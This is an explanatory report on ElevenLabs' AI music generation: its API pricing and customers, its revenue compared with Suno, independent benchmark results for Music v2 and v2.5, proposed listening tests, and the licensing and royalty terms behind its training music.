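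ElevenLabs competes for the same songwriters through ElevenMusic, but it also sells to companies that never send their users to an ElevenLabs site. One is Splice, where producers find recorded sounds for their tracks. According to Wieduwilt, their agreement covers three Splice tools: Variations, Craft and Magic Fit. Splice's customers are musicians who already work in other software, and many may want a new version of a sound more than a finished song.

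Mozart AI, which makes a music production tool, uses the ElevenLabs API to edit stems and create full songs. Its chief executive, Sundar Arvind, says in a testimonial on ElevenLabs' product page that the companies have worked together since Mozart AI began. Replit, a service that builds software from written instructions, uses ElevenLabs to generate music, speech and sound effects for its customers' apps. It charges customers ElevenLabs' own rate and deducts the amount from their Replit credits.

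Charging by the minute suits these customers because their bill follows their use. But it also makes a popular app expensive to run. If 10,000 people each make ten one-minute tracks a month in an app, its developer owes ElevenLabs $15,000 at the list price, whether or not those people pay for the app. Suno faces a similar problem with its free users, but it can give them a cheaper model and fewer downloads. ElevenLabs leaves it to its API customers to set such limits for their own users. It negotiates separate terms with large companies.

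### How small music is within ElevenLabs

More than 100 million people have used Suno, and over two million pay for it, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*. Its annual recurring revenue (current subscription income scaled up to a year) passed $300 million in February 2026. The research firm Sacra estimated it at $147 million in September 2025. The February figures work out to about $12.50 a month per paying subscriber, which is between the prices of the Pro and Premier plans. Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June.

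ElevenLabs is larger than Suno. Its annual recurring revenue was $350 million at the end of 2025 and passed $500 million by May 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs's $11B valuation is more than twice the size of Suno's*. Sacra's *ElevenLabs* estimates $700 million for November 2026. Sacra's estimate for the end of 2025 was $20 million below the company's own figure, so its numbers are probably close.

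The $11 billion valuation dates from February. On 30 September, ElevenLabs announced that investors had bought $300 million of shares from its employees, rather than from the company, at a price that valued it at $22 billion, about four times Suno's June valuation.

Most of this value comes from speech. Sacra attributes part of the company's growth to voice agents for customer support, with customers such as Revolut and Klarna. ElevenLabs says employees at two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies use its products, but that figure covers every product, so those companies don't necessarily buy music. ElevenLabs lists music as one of 20 products on its pricing page, and most of the others generate, transcribe or process speech.

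ElevenLabs doesn't publish its music revenue, so it can only be estimated roughly. Sacra reports nearly 14 million songs generated since August 2025. If each lasted three minutes, they would have brought in about $6.3 million at $0.15 a minute, or $12.6 million at $0.30. Many of the songs were probably free or shorter than three minutes, which would lower the estimate, while app subscriptions and large contracts would raise it. Even $12.6 million is about 2.5% of the $500 million in annual revenue that ElevenLabs had reached by May. Suno's revenue of $300 million, nearly all of it from music, is more than 20 times the higher estimate.

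## How well it performs in tests

ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have published any quality measurements for Music v2 or v2.5. ElevenLabs says in its May launch post that v2 handles complex vocals and composition "at a level that wasn't possible before", and Mulliner calls v2.5 "a step up in quality across genres".

The best outside evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and collects blind votes on their music. Its voters preferred v2 to v1 for instrumental music, but rated the two about equally for songs with singing. For both kinds of music, they rated v2 below the best models from Suno and from Mureka, another music generator.

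### Blind votes on songs with singing

According to Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, an evaluator listens to two tracks made from the same prompt, without knowing which models made them, and picks one. Each model makes only one track of about three minutes per prompt, so no developer benefits from picking the best of several attempts. Artificial Analysis brings the tracks to a similar loudness and converts them to the same MP3 format. Anyone can vote on its website, but only votes from its own panel count towards the ratings. Artificial Analysis takes no payment from developers for a listing or a good result.

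A vote shows only which of two tracks one person liked better. To combine thousands of votes into a ranking, Artificial Analysis uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system a rating $R$ and predicts each result from the gap between two ratings. It puts the ratings on a scale like Elo, the system used for chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that a listener prefers model A to model B is

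$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

The program looks for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. If $n_{AB}$ is the number of times evaluators preferred A to B, it maximises

$$\sum_{A,B} n_{AB}\,\log P(A\text{ beats }B)$$

Only the gaps matter, so one model needs a fixed rating. Artificial Analysis sets MiniMax Music 3.0 at 1000.

The ratings below are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, which uses a statistical method introduced in October 2026. Each model took part in 3,000 to 3,400 comparisons. The last column shows the formula applied to Music v2.

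| Model | Rating | Expected share of votes for Music v2 against it |
|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1144 | 31% |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 32% |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 36% |
| Mureka V9 | 1063 | 41% |
| Google Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 43% |
| Google Lyria 3 Pro | 1048 | 43% |
| **ElevenLabs Music v2.5** | 1016 | 48% |
| **ElevenLabs Music v2** | 1002 | – |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | 1000 | 50% |
| **ElevenLabs Music v1** | 999 | 50% |
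| MiniMax Music 2.6 | 998 | 51% |
| MiniMax Music 2.5+ | 990 | 52% |
| Melodia v3 | 964 | 55% |

Suno v6 is 128 points ahead of Music v2.5. Since $10^{128/400}$ is about 2.09, the formula gives Suno $2.09/3.09$, or 68%, of the votes. That is a clear lead, but listeners would still choose the ElevenLabs track almost one time in three. A user who generates several versions of a song could easily get one they like better than a single Suno track.

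The differences between ElevenLabs' own models are much smaller. Each rating has a 95% confidence interval of 18 points either way. If the errors in two ratings are independent, the gap between them is uncertain by about 25 points ($18\sqrt{2}$) either way. Music v2 is three points ahead of v1, so the true gap could be from 22 points behind to 28 ahead. Even at the top of that range, v2 would win only 54% of comparisons with v1. Music v2.5 is 14 points ahead of v2, so it would be expected to win 52% of comparisons with v2, with a plausible range of 48% to 56%.

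These votes are strong evidence against a large improvement in ordinary songs with vocals, at least for these listeners, but weaker evidence about the features ElevenLabs promoted in May. The models write their own lyrics from the prompt, so the votes reflect the lyrics as well as the singing. If ElevenLabs uses the same language model to write lyrics for v1 and v2, poor lyrics could hide an improvement in the voice.

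Evaluators can also vote after playing only ten seconds of each track, which in a three-minute song may not include the first chorus. Nobody supplies a composition plan or regenerates a weak section, so a brand that relies on those controls could get better results from v2 than these ratings indicate.

### Instrumental music

Music v2 did better against v1 on music without singing. Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard* ranks models by website users' votes, which suggests it predates the move to a private panel. It includes v2 but not v2.5 or Suno v6, so it probably dates from summer or early autumn 2026.

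On that board, v2 had a rating of 1050 from 2,170 comparisons and v1 had 1002 from 697. With a 48-point lead, v2 would be expected to win 57% of votes against v1. Combining the two confidence intervals as before gives a range of 53% to 60%, so the improvement is probably real. But v2 ranked tenth of 16 models. Mureka V9 led with 1177, followed by Suno v5.5 with 1171, and either would win about two thirds of comparisons with v2.

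The ratings on the two boards aren't directly comparable, because they come from different voters and the instrumental board fixes an older Google model, Lyria 2, at 1000. A score of 1050 there doesn't mean that v2 is better at instrumentals than at songs. Comparing v2 with v1 on each board is more useful, and the results fit ElevenLabs' claim of better instrumentation more closely than its claim of better vocals.

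*Music Arena* (2025), which describes an academic project of the same kind, argues that repeated voting on one site gives more consistent scores than separate listening studies, because every model is tested with the same procedure and the same pool of voters. Separate studies use different prompts, listeners and competing models, and the recent academic ones have mostly left ElevenLabs out.

### WildSongBench

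WildSongBench is a set of 192 song requests written by real users, 94 labelled Chinese and 98 English, across 15 genre groups. In September 2026, the team behind YuE2, the model that writes a score before it generates audio, used these requests to compare 17 system configurations. Two were configurations of YuE2, and none was from ElevenLabs.

The main results in *YuE2* are automatic scores. SongBench and SongEval estimate how experts or listeners would rate a song. Prompt match is a score out of 5 from a general audio model, and the last column is the share of speech sounds that a speech recogniser marked as wrong.

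| System | SongBench average | SongEval average | Prompt match | Wrong speech sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuE2, best of eight | 6.9632 | 4.30 | 4.70 | 9.8% |
| Mureka 9 | 6.9377 | 4.41 | 4.64 | 11.7% |
| Suno v5 | 6.8721 | 4.36 | 4.59 | 8.1% |
| YuE2 | 6.7316 | 4.26 | 4.68 | 8.4% |
| Suno v5.5 | 6.7150 | 4.22 | 4.59 | 6.0% |
| Suno v4.5 | 6.6995 | 4.37 | 4.41 | 5.8% |
| Suno v6 | 6.5562 | 4.31 | 4.63 | 7.6% |
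| Suno v6-wild | 6.4195 | 4.22 | 4.59 | 7.5% |
| LeVo 2 | 6.3247 | 4.02 | 3.95 | 26.1% |
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | 6.3222 | 4.10 | 4.57 | 24.6% |
| MiniMax Music 3 | 6.2830 | 4.10 | 4.44 | 6.3% |
| HeartMuLa | 6.2483 | 4.55 | 3.49 | 10.7% |
| Muse | 6.0349 | 3.79 | 4.40 | 33.4% |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 6.0118 | 3.85 | 4.58 | 7.5% |
| DiffRhythm 2 | 5.2428 | 3.52 | 4.09 | 18.4% |
| YuE1 | 4.9165 | 3.22 | 3.73 | 36.4% |
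| SongBloom | 4.2350 | 3.21 | 3.03 | 19.2% |

YuE2's first place is weak evidence that it is the best model, because its developers ran the test and gave it more attempts than its competitors. Every other row uses the clearer of two songs per prompt. For the top row, the team generated eight songs per prompt and chose mainly by SongBench's musicality score, which is also one of the seven scores in the SongBench average. With two attempts, YuE2 came third, behind Mureka 9 and Suno v5.

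Choosing the best of more attempts raises a model's score even if the model stays the same. If the scores of repeated attempts follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of eight is on average $1.42\sigma$ above the mean. Part of that increase comes from better songs and part from songs the scorer happened to overrate. The extra attempts raised YuE2's SongBench average by 0.23 but barely changed how often human experts preferred it to six commercial systems. Counting ties as half, it received an average of 48.0% of their preferences with two attempts and 48.4% with eight.

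Those experts were paid annotators with conservatory training or a background in audio AI. They listened to at least 30 seconds of each song without knowing which system had made it. The team also hid checks among the questions, such as pairs of identical recordings, and required at least four correct answers out of five in every batch. Their overall preferences differ sharply from the automatic ranking:

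| Opponent of YuE2, best of eight | Opponent's SongBench average | Preferred YuE2 | Preferred the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mureka 9 | 6.94 | 41% | 43% |
| Suno v5 | 6.87 | 40% | 40% |
| Suno v5.5 | 6.72 | 36% | 47% |
| Suno v4.5 | 6.70 | 57% | 31% |
| Suno v6 | 6.56 | 32% | 59% |
| Suno v6-wild | 6.42 | 40% | 45% |

YuE2 scores higher on SongBench than all six opponents, but the experts clearly preferred it only to Suno v4.5. SongBench is furthest off on Suno v6, which has the second-lowest average of the six even though the experts preferred it to YuE2 by the widest margin. Artificial Analysis' voters also put Suno v6 first, so two separate groups of listeners disagree with SongBench.

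Music v2's SongBench score can't be estimated from that of MiniMax Music 2.6, which averages 6.32 on SongBench and is level with v2 in the blind votes. The blind votes and SongBench rank Suno v6 too differently for a tie in one to suggest similar scores in the other.

Other recent comparisons leave ElevenLabs out too. Feng and colleagues compare StepAudio 3 Music with Mureka V9, MiniMax Music 3 and two Suno models. *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a blind test with 50 professional raters in which Qwen-Music won 50.3% of comparisons with Suno v5.5 and 66.7% with MiniMax Music 2.6. ElevenLabs sells an API, so lack of access doesn't explain the omission. Suno had no official public API as of July 2026, yet all of these studies include it.

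### What automatic scorers can and can't hear

SongBench is a neural network that predicts expert ratings. Wu, Lei and colleagues (*SongBench*, 2026) collected 20,000 songs and had at least three trained musicians rate each one from 1 to 10 on vocals, instruments, melody, structure, arrangement, mixing and overall musicality. They kept 11,717 songs after discarding unreliable ratings. Suno v4, v4.5 and v5 generated 12,000 of the original songs, and the rest came from three open models and professional recordings, so the network was not trained on any ElevenLabs tracks.

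The scorer is good at telling strong systems from weak ones. On songs from generators or versions outside its training data, its musicality scores correlated with expert ratings at 0.84 for individual songs and 0.98 for system averages. It is much less reliable when the songs are of similar quality. Wu and colleagues had it predict which of two songs experts would rate higher, where chance would give 50%. It was right 86% of the time when one song came from Suno and the other from LeVo, an open model, but only 62% when both came from Suno. It would have difficulty detecting a small difference between Music v2 and v2.5.

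*SongEval* (2025) describes an older scorer, based on about 140 hours of English and Chinese songs, that predicts ratings for qualities such as coherence, memorability and naturalness. Wu and colleagues found that it gave Suno v4.5, v4.5+ and v5 almost identical scores, and that it was right only 55% of the time when both songs came from Suno. A model can also score well because it was trained to suit SongEval. HeartMuLa's developers used SongEval to select some of their training examples, and HeartMuLa has the highest SongEval score in WildSongBench but only the twelfth-highest SongBench average.

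The prompt-match score works differently. A language model first gives each requested feature, such as genre, mood or tempo, a weight $w$ from 0 to 5. In most cases an audio model then gives the song a match score $s$ from 0 to 5 for each feature, and the result is the weighted average:

$$C=\frac{\sum_d w_d\,s_d}{\sum_d w_d}$$

If genre has a weight of 5 and a match of 4, and tempo has a weight of 2 and a match of 1, the song scores $22/7$, or 3.1. The whole song gets only one genre score, so a track that moved from opera to metal at the wrong moment could score as well as one that switched on time. SongBench could even penalise a successful switch, because its structure rating favours natural transitions.

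Changing just the last step of generation can raise the scores but make the music sound worse. M-A-P's *YuE2-3B*, a model card from one of the groups behind YuE2, describes two decoders that turn the model's output into sound. The older one gets higher musicality scores, but the newer one sounds better. The group recommends the newer decoder for users and the older one for reproducing the benchmark.

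Some of these problems come from the age of the training data. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer trained on public votes and expert ratings, with a separate correction for each generator released after the training. Using a scorer like this on Music v2.5 would therefore probably require some new human votes first.

### Testing the launch claims

None of the ratings above measures the abilities that ElevenLabs announced in May. The most careful hands-on review is from Nishimura, who tested v2 through the API on 17 June 2026, but it covers only three short pieces. The only support for most of the claims seems to be ElevenLabs' own statements and examples.

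Better tests would not be very expensive. As minimum standards for a listening study, *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (October 2026) recommends reporting how the researchers chose the prompts and how many outputs each system made, hiding the systems' names, and playing the songs in a different random order for each listener. Several people should judge each song, and each person should judge several songs, so that one unusual listener or track doesn't decide the result.

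The smaller the difference between two systems, the more judgements are needed to detect it. Detecting a 60% preference, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level, takes about 194 independent judgements. The YuE2 team collected roughly 200 to 220 for each pair of systems. Detecting a 52% preference takes about 4,900, so a small study couldn't show whether v2.5 is slightly better than v2.

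No independent evidence supports the claim about changing genre within a song. Scenario, which hosts the model, advises customers to keep to one genre per song. A fair test would use 40 pairs of contrasting genres and make three versions of a song for each pair: one with v2, one with v1, and one by joining separately generated tracks. Listeners would name the genre of each section and choose the version that sounds most like a single piece. The joined tracks would almost always contain the right genres, so v2 would have to match them on genre and beat them on coherence.

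For fast rap, the closest available evidence is the Artificial Analysis arena, which can rank models on hip-hop and rap prompts separately. But a listener may prefer a slow rap with a good beat, so a high rating wouldn't show that the model can keep up with dense lyrics. A direct test would put the same 100-word verse into chunks of 40, 25, 20 and 16 seconds, since v2 keeps to the planned length. The last version needs about eight syllables a second. People who haven't seen the lyrics would write down what they hear, and the researchers would calculate the word error rate:

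$$\text{error rate}=\frac{\text{wrong words}+\text{missing words}+\text{added words}}{\text{words in the lyrics}}$$

In a 100-word verse, four wrong words, seven missing and one added would give an error rate of 12%. Reporting missing words separately would show whether the model skips lyrics to save time. Playing listeners the same verse by a human rapper, mixed with similar backing music, would show how many errors come from the listeners.

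No one outside ElevenLabs seems to have tested sound effects either. Researchers could write 50 plans in which a new chunk starts with a thunderclap and 50 otherwise identical plans without one. Listeners would mark any thunder they hear and when it starts. The plans without thunder are needed because people might mistake a cymbal crash or a low drum for the effect. The results would give a success rate, a false-alarm rate and the typical delay, which matters if the thunder has to match a picture on screen.

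Nishimura's one Japanese song, with its misread kanji, is not enough to test ElevenLabs' claim that v2 handles languages better than v1. WildSongBench covers mainly English and Chinese, and Artificial Analysis publishes no ratings by language. A useful test would give both models the same lyrics in ten languages and have native speakers count the errors. For Japanese, it would use two versions of each song, one with lyrics in kanji and one in hiragana. Errors only in the kanji version would suggest misread characters, while errors in both would suggest a pronunciation problem.

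There is slightly more evidence on continuity between sections, but it is indirect. Nishimura's files matched their planned lengths, but a song of the right length can still change singer halfway through. The arena uses three-minute tracks, where such faults could lose a model votes, but only if evaluators listen beyond the opening. Researchers could test for a change of singer by playing listeners two short vocal passages and asking whether the same person sings both. The pairs would come from different sections of one v2 song, from two separate v2 songs with the same prompt, or from different sections of a human recording. If v2 keeps its singer consistent, listeners should say "same" about as often for pairs from one v2 song as for pairs from the human recording.

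Anyone with an audio editor can test the promise that inpainting leaves the rest of a song exactly as it was, without a panel of listeners. They can line up the original and edited WAV files and subtract one from the other. If the promise holds, the result should be silence outside the regenerated section.

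## The music used for training and how its owners are paid

Users can't check where the training music came from, so they depend on statements from ElevenLabs and the companies that license music to it. Five such companies are known, not counting Universal, whose agreement covers a different product. ElevenLabs hasn't said which of their recordings it used for Music v2, and only Kobalt's payment terms are public in any detail.

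| Partner | Deal became public | Whose music | Who decides to take part | Known payment terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SourceAudio | July 2025 | Production music libraries and independent labels | The catalogue's owner | Up front or over the length of the deal |
| LANDR | August 2025 | Independent artists who distribute through LANDR | The artist | 25% of LANDR's net licensing revenue |
| Merlin | August 2025 | Independent labels and distributors | Merlin's members | Reportedly similar to Kobalt's |
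| Kobalt | August 2025 | Songwriters | Kobalt's clients | Share of a royalty pool |
| Believe | April 2026 | Independent artists | Not public | Not public |

To train on a song without legal risk, a company needs permission to use both the recording and the composition. This favours music whose owners control both, and most of these deals seem designed around such music.

### LANDR and SourceAudio

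When Music v1 came out in August 2025, Billboard reported that ElevenLabs had already signed a deal with LANDR, which sells music production tools and distributes independent artists' recordings to streaming services. Billboard did not give the deal's terms.

LANDR collects training music through an opt-in programme called Fair Trade AI. Sound On Sound's *LANDR reveal Fair Trade AI programme* describes the original terms. LANDR offered artists 20% of the proceeds from tools trained on their music, and artists could leave at any time. They had to hold the full publishing rights to their songs, so that one person could give permission for both copyrights. LANDR was then planning its own tools, such as one that suggests a bass line to fit a recorded guitar, and it promised not to sell the data to third parties.

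The programme has since become a business that licenses tracks to other AI companies. According to AudioTechnology's *Next Phase for Fair AI* (2026), more than 30,000 artists have opted in and contributed hundreds of thousands of tracks. LANDR hasn't publicly explained how this fits with its earlier promise, or said whether it asked the first participants to agree again.

In July 2026, LANDR raised the artists' share of net licensing revenue to 25%, which it divides according to each artist's contribution to the dataset. If that revenue were $1 million, the artists would receive $250,000, or about $8 each on average. LANDR said it would make the first payouts later that month, almost a year after Billboard reported the ElevenLabs deal. It also set aside $1 million for advances, which Sound On Sound's *LANDR expand Fair Trade AI programme* (2026) describes as recoupable, meaning that LANDR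 deducts them from an artist's later earnings. The announcement doesn't name any of the AI companies that pay for the music, so how much ElevenLabs pays is unknown.

SourceAudio runs a platform where film, television and advertising companies find music to license. On 22 July 2025, it announced that it had become ElevenLabs' preferred music licensing partner (SourceAudio, 2025). Its platform hosts 33 million songs, and the owners of 14 million of them had opted into its AI training programme. Many of its catalogues contain production music, which composers write for adverts and programmes. This music is close to what ElevenLabs' business customers want from a generator.

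ElevenLabs probably received far fewer than 14 million songs. SourceAudio's chief executive, Andrew Harding, said the company had "activated many" of its catalogues for the deal, which implies others were not included. Digital Music News' *ElevenLabs Comes Out Swinging With an AI Music Generator* also noted it was unclear whether every track was usable.

According to SourceAudio's *A New Chapter in Music Licensing* (2025), rights holders see the price, structure and intended use of each deal before deciding whether to join. But the rights holder may be a library that bought the track outright, so the composer doesn't always get to decide.

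SourceAudio hasn't published what ElevenLabs pays. Its training licences from May 2025, before it announced the ElevenLabs deal, added more than $1.35 million in annual revenue for the participating owners. Spread evenly over all 14 million songs, that would be about ten cents a song each year, but actual payments varied widely, and some catalogues earned more than $100,000 a year.

### Merlin, Kobalt and Believe

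Merlin and Kobalt bring in better-known music, but Billboard reported that artists and songwriters could at first take part only if Merlin's members and Kobalt completely controlled their recordings and compositions. This would exclude a Kobalt songwriter's song if it came out on a Universal label or had a co-writer at another publisher.

The opt-in condition makes the usable catalogue much smaller than Kobalt's million songs or Merlin's 15% of the recorded music market. The Express Tribune's *ElevenLabs unveils AI music generator for commercial use* (2025) lists Adele, Nirvana and Mitski among the artists Merlin represents, and Beck and Bon Iver among those Kobalt represents. Nobody has reported that any of them opted in.

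Songwriters who opted in may have agreed to something narrower than what ElevenLabs later built. In an email that Billboard obtained, Kobalt told its clients the model would power a production music library for studios, brands and creators, and listed background music, novelty songs and music for social media posts as uses. In April 2026, ElevenLabs launched ElevenMusic as a streaming and remixing service for fans. Billboard called this a significant shift in the business plan and said it was unclear whether the payment structure would change. It is also unclear whether songwriters could accept the original use and refuse the new one.

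Believe distributes and promotes independent artists, and owns TuneCore, a service for musicians who release their own recordings. Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks* reported Believe's licence with ElevenLabs on 30 April 2026. Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, said AI platforms "need to compensate artists fairly for training", but neither company published a rate or said whether artists have to opt in. According to Axios, Believe's deal with Suno covers only participating artists, so the ElevenLabs deal may work the same way.

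### What happened to Eleven Music Pro

In its August 2025 press release, ElevenLabs said it had developed the first model with "a range of partners". It then announced the Merlin and Kobalt agreements separately and linked them to Eleven Music Pro, a model it planned to release "in the coming months". A source told Billboard that ElevenLabs would train Pro on music from the Merlin and Kobalt rights holders who opted in.

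Later coverage often missed this distinction. Wieduwilt (2026), in *ElevenLabs Music Marketplace lets AI song creators earn money*, stated that ElevenLabs had trained its first model on licensed data from Kobalt and Merlin before launch. In the press release, which is the better source, the heads of Kobalt and Merlin describe Pro as still to come. Music Business Worldwide's *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals* reported it that way the same day.

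That leaves SourceAudio and LANDR as the most likely named sources for Music v1. There were probably others, because chief executive Mati Staniszewski mentioned partners that the press release hadn't named. Asked about the data, he said the company was "strictly using data we have access to", according to Data Phoenix's *ElevenLabs launches an AI music generator that creates full songs*, but a company can have access to music without having a licence to train on it.

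ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have released a model called Eleven Music Pro. (The Pro plans in ElevenMusic and on the company's price list are subscriptions.) Its next music model, v2, came out almost ten months after v1. ElevenLabs hasn't said whether it renamed Pro as v2 or abandoned Pro.

The first explanation seems more likely. Music v2 was the first model after v1, and ElevenLabs had obtained a two-year licence from Kobalt for such a model, so it would be strange to leave that music unused. However, the v2 launch post mentions Believe but not Merlin or Kobalt, whose involvement would have been worth advertising. Music v2 was therefore probably trained on some Merlin and Kobalt music, but this is unconfirmed and the amount could be small.

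The evidence that v2 was trained on Believe's catalogue is weaker. According to The Decoder, ElevenLabs said that some of the licensed data came through Believe. But in its launch post, ElevenLabs says only that the release "builds on growing alignment across the music industry", and gives its collaborations with Believe as an example. Wieduwilt described that passage the same way in launch coverage, so ElevenLabs probably hasn't changed it, and The Decoder may have read too much into it.

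v2 came out 26 days after the Believe announcement, which left little time to prepare a new catalogue and train on it, although Believe could have supplied music before the deal became public. ElevenLabs could more easily have trained v2.5 on Believe's music, but Mulliner doesn't name any training sources in the announcement of that model.

### "Trained only on licensed data"

ElevenLabs said v2 learned only from licensed music, according to the launch announcement quoted by Pulse 2.0. In the launch post now on its site, the company instead describes the model as "built in partnership with artists, labels, and publishers". ElevenLabs hasn't explained the change.

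On its product page for Music v2, ElevenLabs described the model as "Trained on licensed data only." In April, before v2 came out, the company's music strategy lead, Derek Cournoyer, referred to "our fully licensed music model" in a statement that Music Business Worldwide published.

The "only" wording would be false if the training set included a single unlicensed recording, whereas "built in partnership" would be true of a model trained on any mixture of music, as long as some artists, labels and publishers helped. ElevenLabs also used "built in partnership" for v1, which it says came before the Merlin and Kobalt music. An artist can also be a partner without supplying training data. Art Garfunkel and Liza Minnelli, for example, appeared on an album of AI-assisted music that ElevenLabs released in January 2026.

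The earlier claim may still be true, since a company's lawyers might prefer softer wording that is easier to defend. The partners have confirmed that the licences exist, which makes the claim plausible, but ElevenLabs could also have used other music. To settle the question, it would have to publish its sources or let an auditor inspect them. Even Suno, which has been sued over its earlier training data, has named licensed Warner music and its own user data as the sources for v6.

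### How Kobalt's royalty pool works

Kobalt's licence is worldwide and lasts two years. In its email, Kobalt told clients they would get a "pro-rata share of a royalty pool", based on how many of their works ElevenLabs used for training. A source told Billboard that the calculation also depends on how popular the songs are on other digital platforms, but wouldn't name the metrics.

A formula that fits this description is

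$$R_i=P\,\frac{n_i\,q_i}{\sum_j n_j\,q_j}$$

Here $R_i$ is the payment to songwriter $i$, $P$ is the money in the pool, $n_i$ is the number of that songwriter's works in the training set, and $q_i$ is the average popularity weight of those works. The sum in the denominator covers everyone in the pool. The real contract may calculate the weights differently.

Suppose that the pool holds $100,000 and only three songwriters take part. All the numbers are invented:

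| Songwriter | Works used | Popularity weight | Weighted works | Payment | Payment by number of works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 1 | 60 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Ben | 30 | 2 | 60 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Cleo | 10 | 8 | 80 | $40,000 | $10,000 |

The weighted works add up to 200, so each earns $500. Cleo supplied a tenth of the music but gets 40% of the money, because each of her songs counts as much as eight of Ana's.

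Payments also depend on who else joins. If a fourth songwriter added 100 works with a weight of 1, the total would rise to 300 and Ana's payment would fall to $20,000, unless the pool also grew. According to The Express Tribune, a Kobalt representative described the deal as revenue sharing, which suggests that the pool rises and falls with ElevenLabs' income from music. The percentage isn't public, so outsiders can't estimate any songwriter's actual payment.

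The reported terms also leave open what happens to a trained model when the licence ends. The model would still reflect the licensed songs, and there is no simple way to remove one song's effect. ElevenLabs might have to retire the model, retrain it or keep paying, or it might owe nothing further. This could matter as early as the second half of 2027, if the two years began when the companies announced the deal.

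### Equal terms for publishers and labels

Kobalt also obtained a "most favoured nations" clause, which requires ElevenLabs to offer Kobalt any better terms it gives another publisher or label. Billboard considered this particularly notable because publishers and songwriters have often earned a lower royalty rate than labels and recording artists. A few months earlier, David Israelite, head of the US National Music Publishers' Association, had argued that a song is worth at least as much as a recording for training an AI model.

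There is a good argument for paying the owners of compositions and recordings at equal rates. A model that generates complete songs needs both, because it learns melody, harmony and lyrics from the composition, and voices, instruments and production from the recording.

The clause also makes it expensive for ElevenLabs to offer a higher rate for a famous catalogue, because it would have to raise Kobalt's rate too, and Merlin's if Merlin has the same protection. This protects smaller rights holders from worse terms, but it may also discourage ElevenLabs from paying extra for the music that would most improve the model. It isn't public whether the clause covers separate products, such as the platform ElevenLabs is planning with Universal.

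### Payment for presence or for influence

The Kobalt formula doesn't include the songs customers generate. A work earns money because it is in the training set, even if it has no noticeable effect on any particular output. More sales may enlarge the pool, but they don't change each songwriter's share of it.

The alternative is to pay for influence. If $r_o$ is the royalty money from output $o$, and $a_{io}$ is songwriter $i$'s share of the influence on that output, the payment becomes

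$$R_i=\sum_o r_o\,a_{io}$$

For each output, the shares add up to 1. Suppose Ana writes calm instrumental music, Ben writes pop and Cleo writes metal, and ElevenLabs' customers mostly want background music for adverts. If Ana's works account for 70% of the influence, Ben's for 20% and Cleo's for 10%, Ana gets $70,000 of the same $100,000, Ben gets $20,000 and Cleo gets $10,000. Under the Kobalt formula, Ana gets $30,000 whatever the customers ask for.

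*Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music* describes one attempt at this approach, a licence from STIM, which collects royalties for more than 100,000 composers and recording artists. The startup Sureel supplies software that calculates how much a training example influenced an output. STIM treats its first licence, with the music generator Songfox, as a pilot.

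The most direct way to measure a song's influence is to retrain the model without it and see how the output changes. Doing this for every song in a training set of 300,000 would take 300,000 additional training runs, so a practical system has to rely on estimates.

Even the direct test can be misleading. If the training set contains two nearly identical country waltzes, removing either one may change nothing, because the model can learn the same things from the other. The test would then measure zero influence for each song, although removing both might noticeably worsen the model's waltzes. Researchers can correct for this by testing many combinations of songs, but that takes far more computation.

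Paying for a work's presence in the training data avoids these problems. Anyone with access to the list of training works can check the count, and songwriters don't have to trust an estimate they can't reproduce. They are also paid for general patterns, such as how a verse leads into a chorus, which a model may learn from thousands of songs at once. The Kobalt safeguards fit this approach because they rule out identifiable soundalikes and existing lyrics, so no single song is supposed to have a large, recognisable effect on an output.

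The main objection is that songwriters whose work is most useful to customers aren't paid more for it. They may also lose the most business, since a generator of advert music competes directly with advert composers but probably not with famous metal songwriters. A pool that counts works also favours prolific songwriters, who have a reason to submit everything they own.

The popularity weight reduces the reward for supplying many works and gives owners of successful songs a reason to take part. But popularity on a streaming service shows how many people want to hear a song, which is a poor guide to how much a model learns from it. Paying by the number of works is reasonable because each work's influence on the model is so hard to measure. The popularity weight is harder to justify, particularly for a model that Kobalt described to its clients as a source of production music.

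### The Universal agreement

In August 2025, Staniszewski said ElevenLabs would "love to work with" the three major music companies, Universal, Sony and Warner. On 10 September 2026, ElevenLabs and Universal Music Group announced a multi-year agreement, ElevenLabs' first with any of the three. ElevenLabs will launch a music platform for fans, and the two companies will develop AI audio products for artists and songwriters.

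Besides remixes, fans will be able to make mashups of two or more songs and new interpretations of tracks by participating artists. The companies also promise "personalized vocal experiences", which they don't define. The Next Web's *ElevenLabs signs its first major-label deal* notes that the announcement names no artists and gives no launch date or financial terms. Staniszewski says the companies will ensure that artists and songwriters "are fairly compensated", but gives no rate.

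The agreement doesn't put Universal's music into the products ElevenLabs already sells. ElevenLabs says in its announcement that the platform will be separate from the music API and ElevenMusic, and Mulliner adds that the agreement is separate from Music v2.5. A brand that generates an advert track with v2.5 therefore can't assume that the model learned from Universal's catalogue or that Universal has approved the result.

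Payment is also simpler for remixing than for training. When a fan remixes a song, the platform can identify it and credit the owners of the recording and composition for each use, without estimating how much the song influenced the result. The companies haven't said whether they will pay this way, or whether ElevenLabs may use Universal's recordings to train a general music model, as opposed to a tool that changes a chosen track.

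### Payments to people who publish tracks

ElevenLabs also pays some people who publish music through its products. These payments are separate from training royalties, which go to the owners of the music used to train a model.

The Music Marketplace, where users license their generated tracks to other customers, opened in ElevenCreative on 19 March 2026. Wieduwilt describes three kinds of licence: social media, paid marketing, and offline uses such as events. The seller's payout depends on the buyer's subscription and how many credits the buyer spends, and the seller can take it in dollars or ElevenLabs credits. ElevenLabs doesn't publish a fixed percentage.

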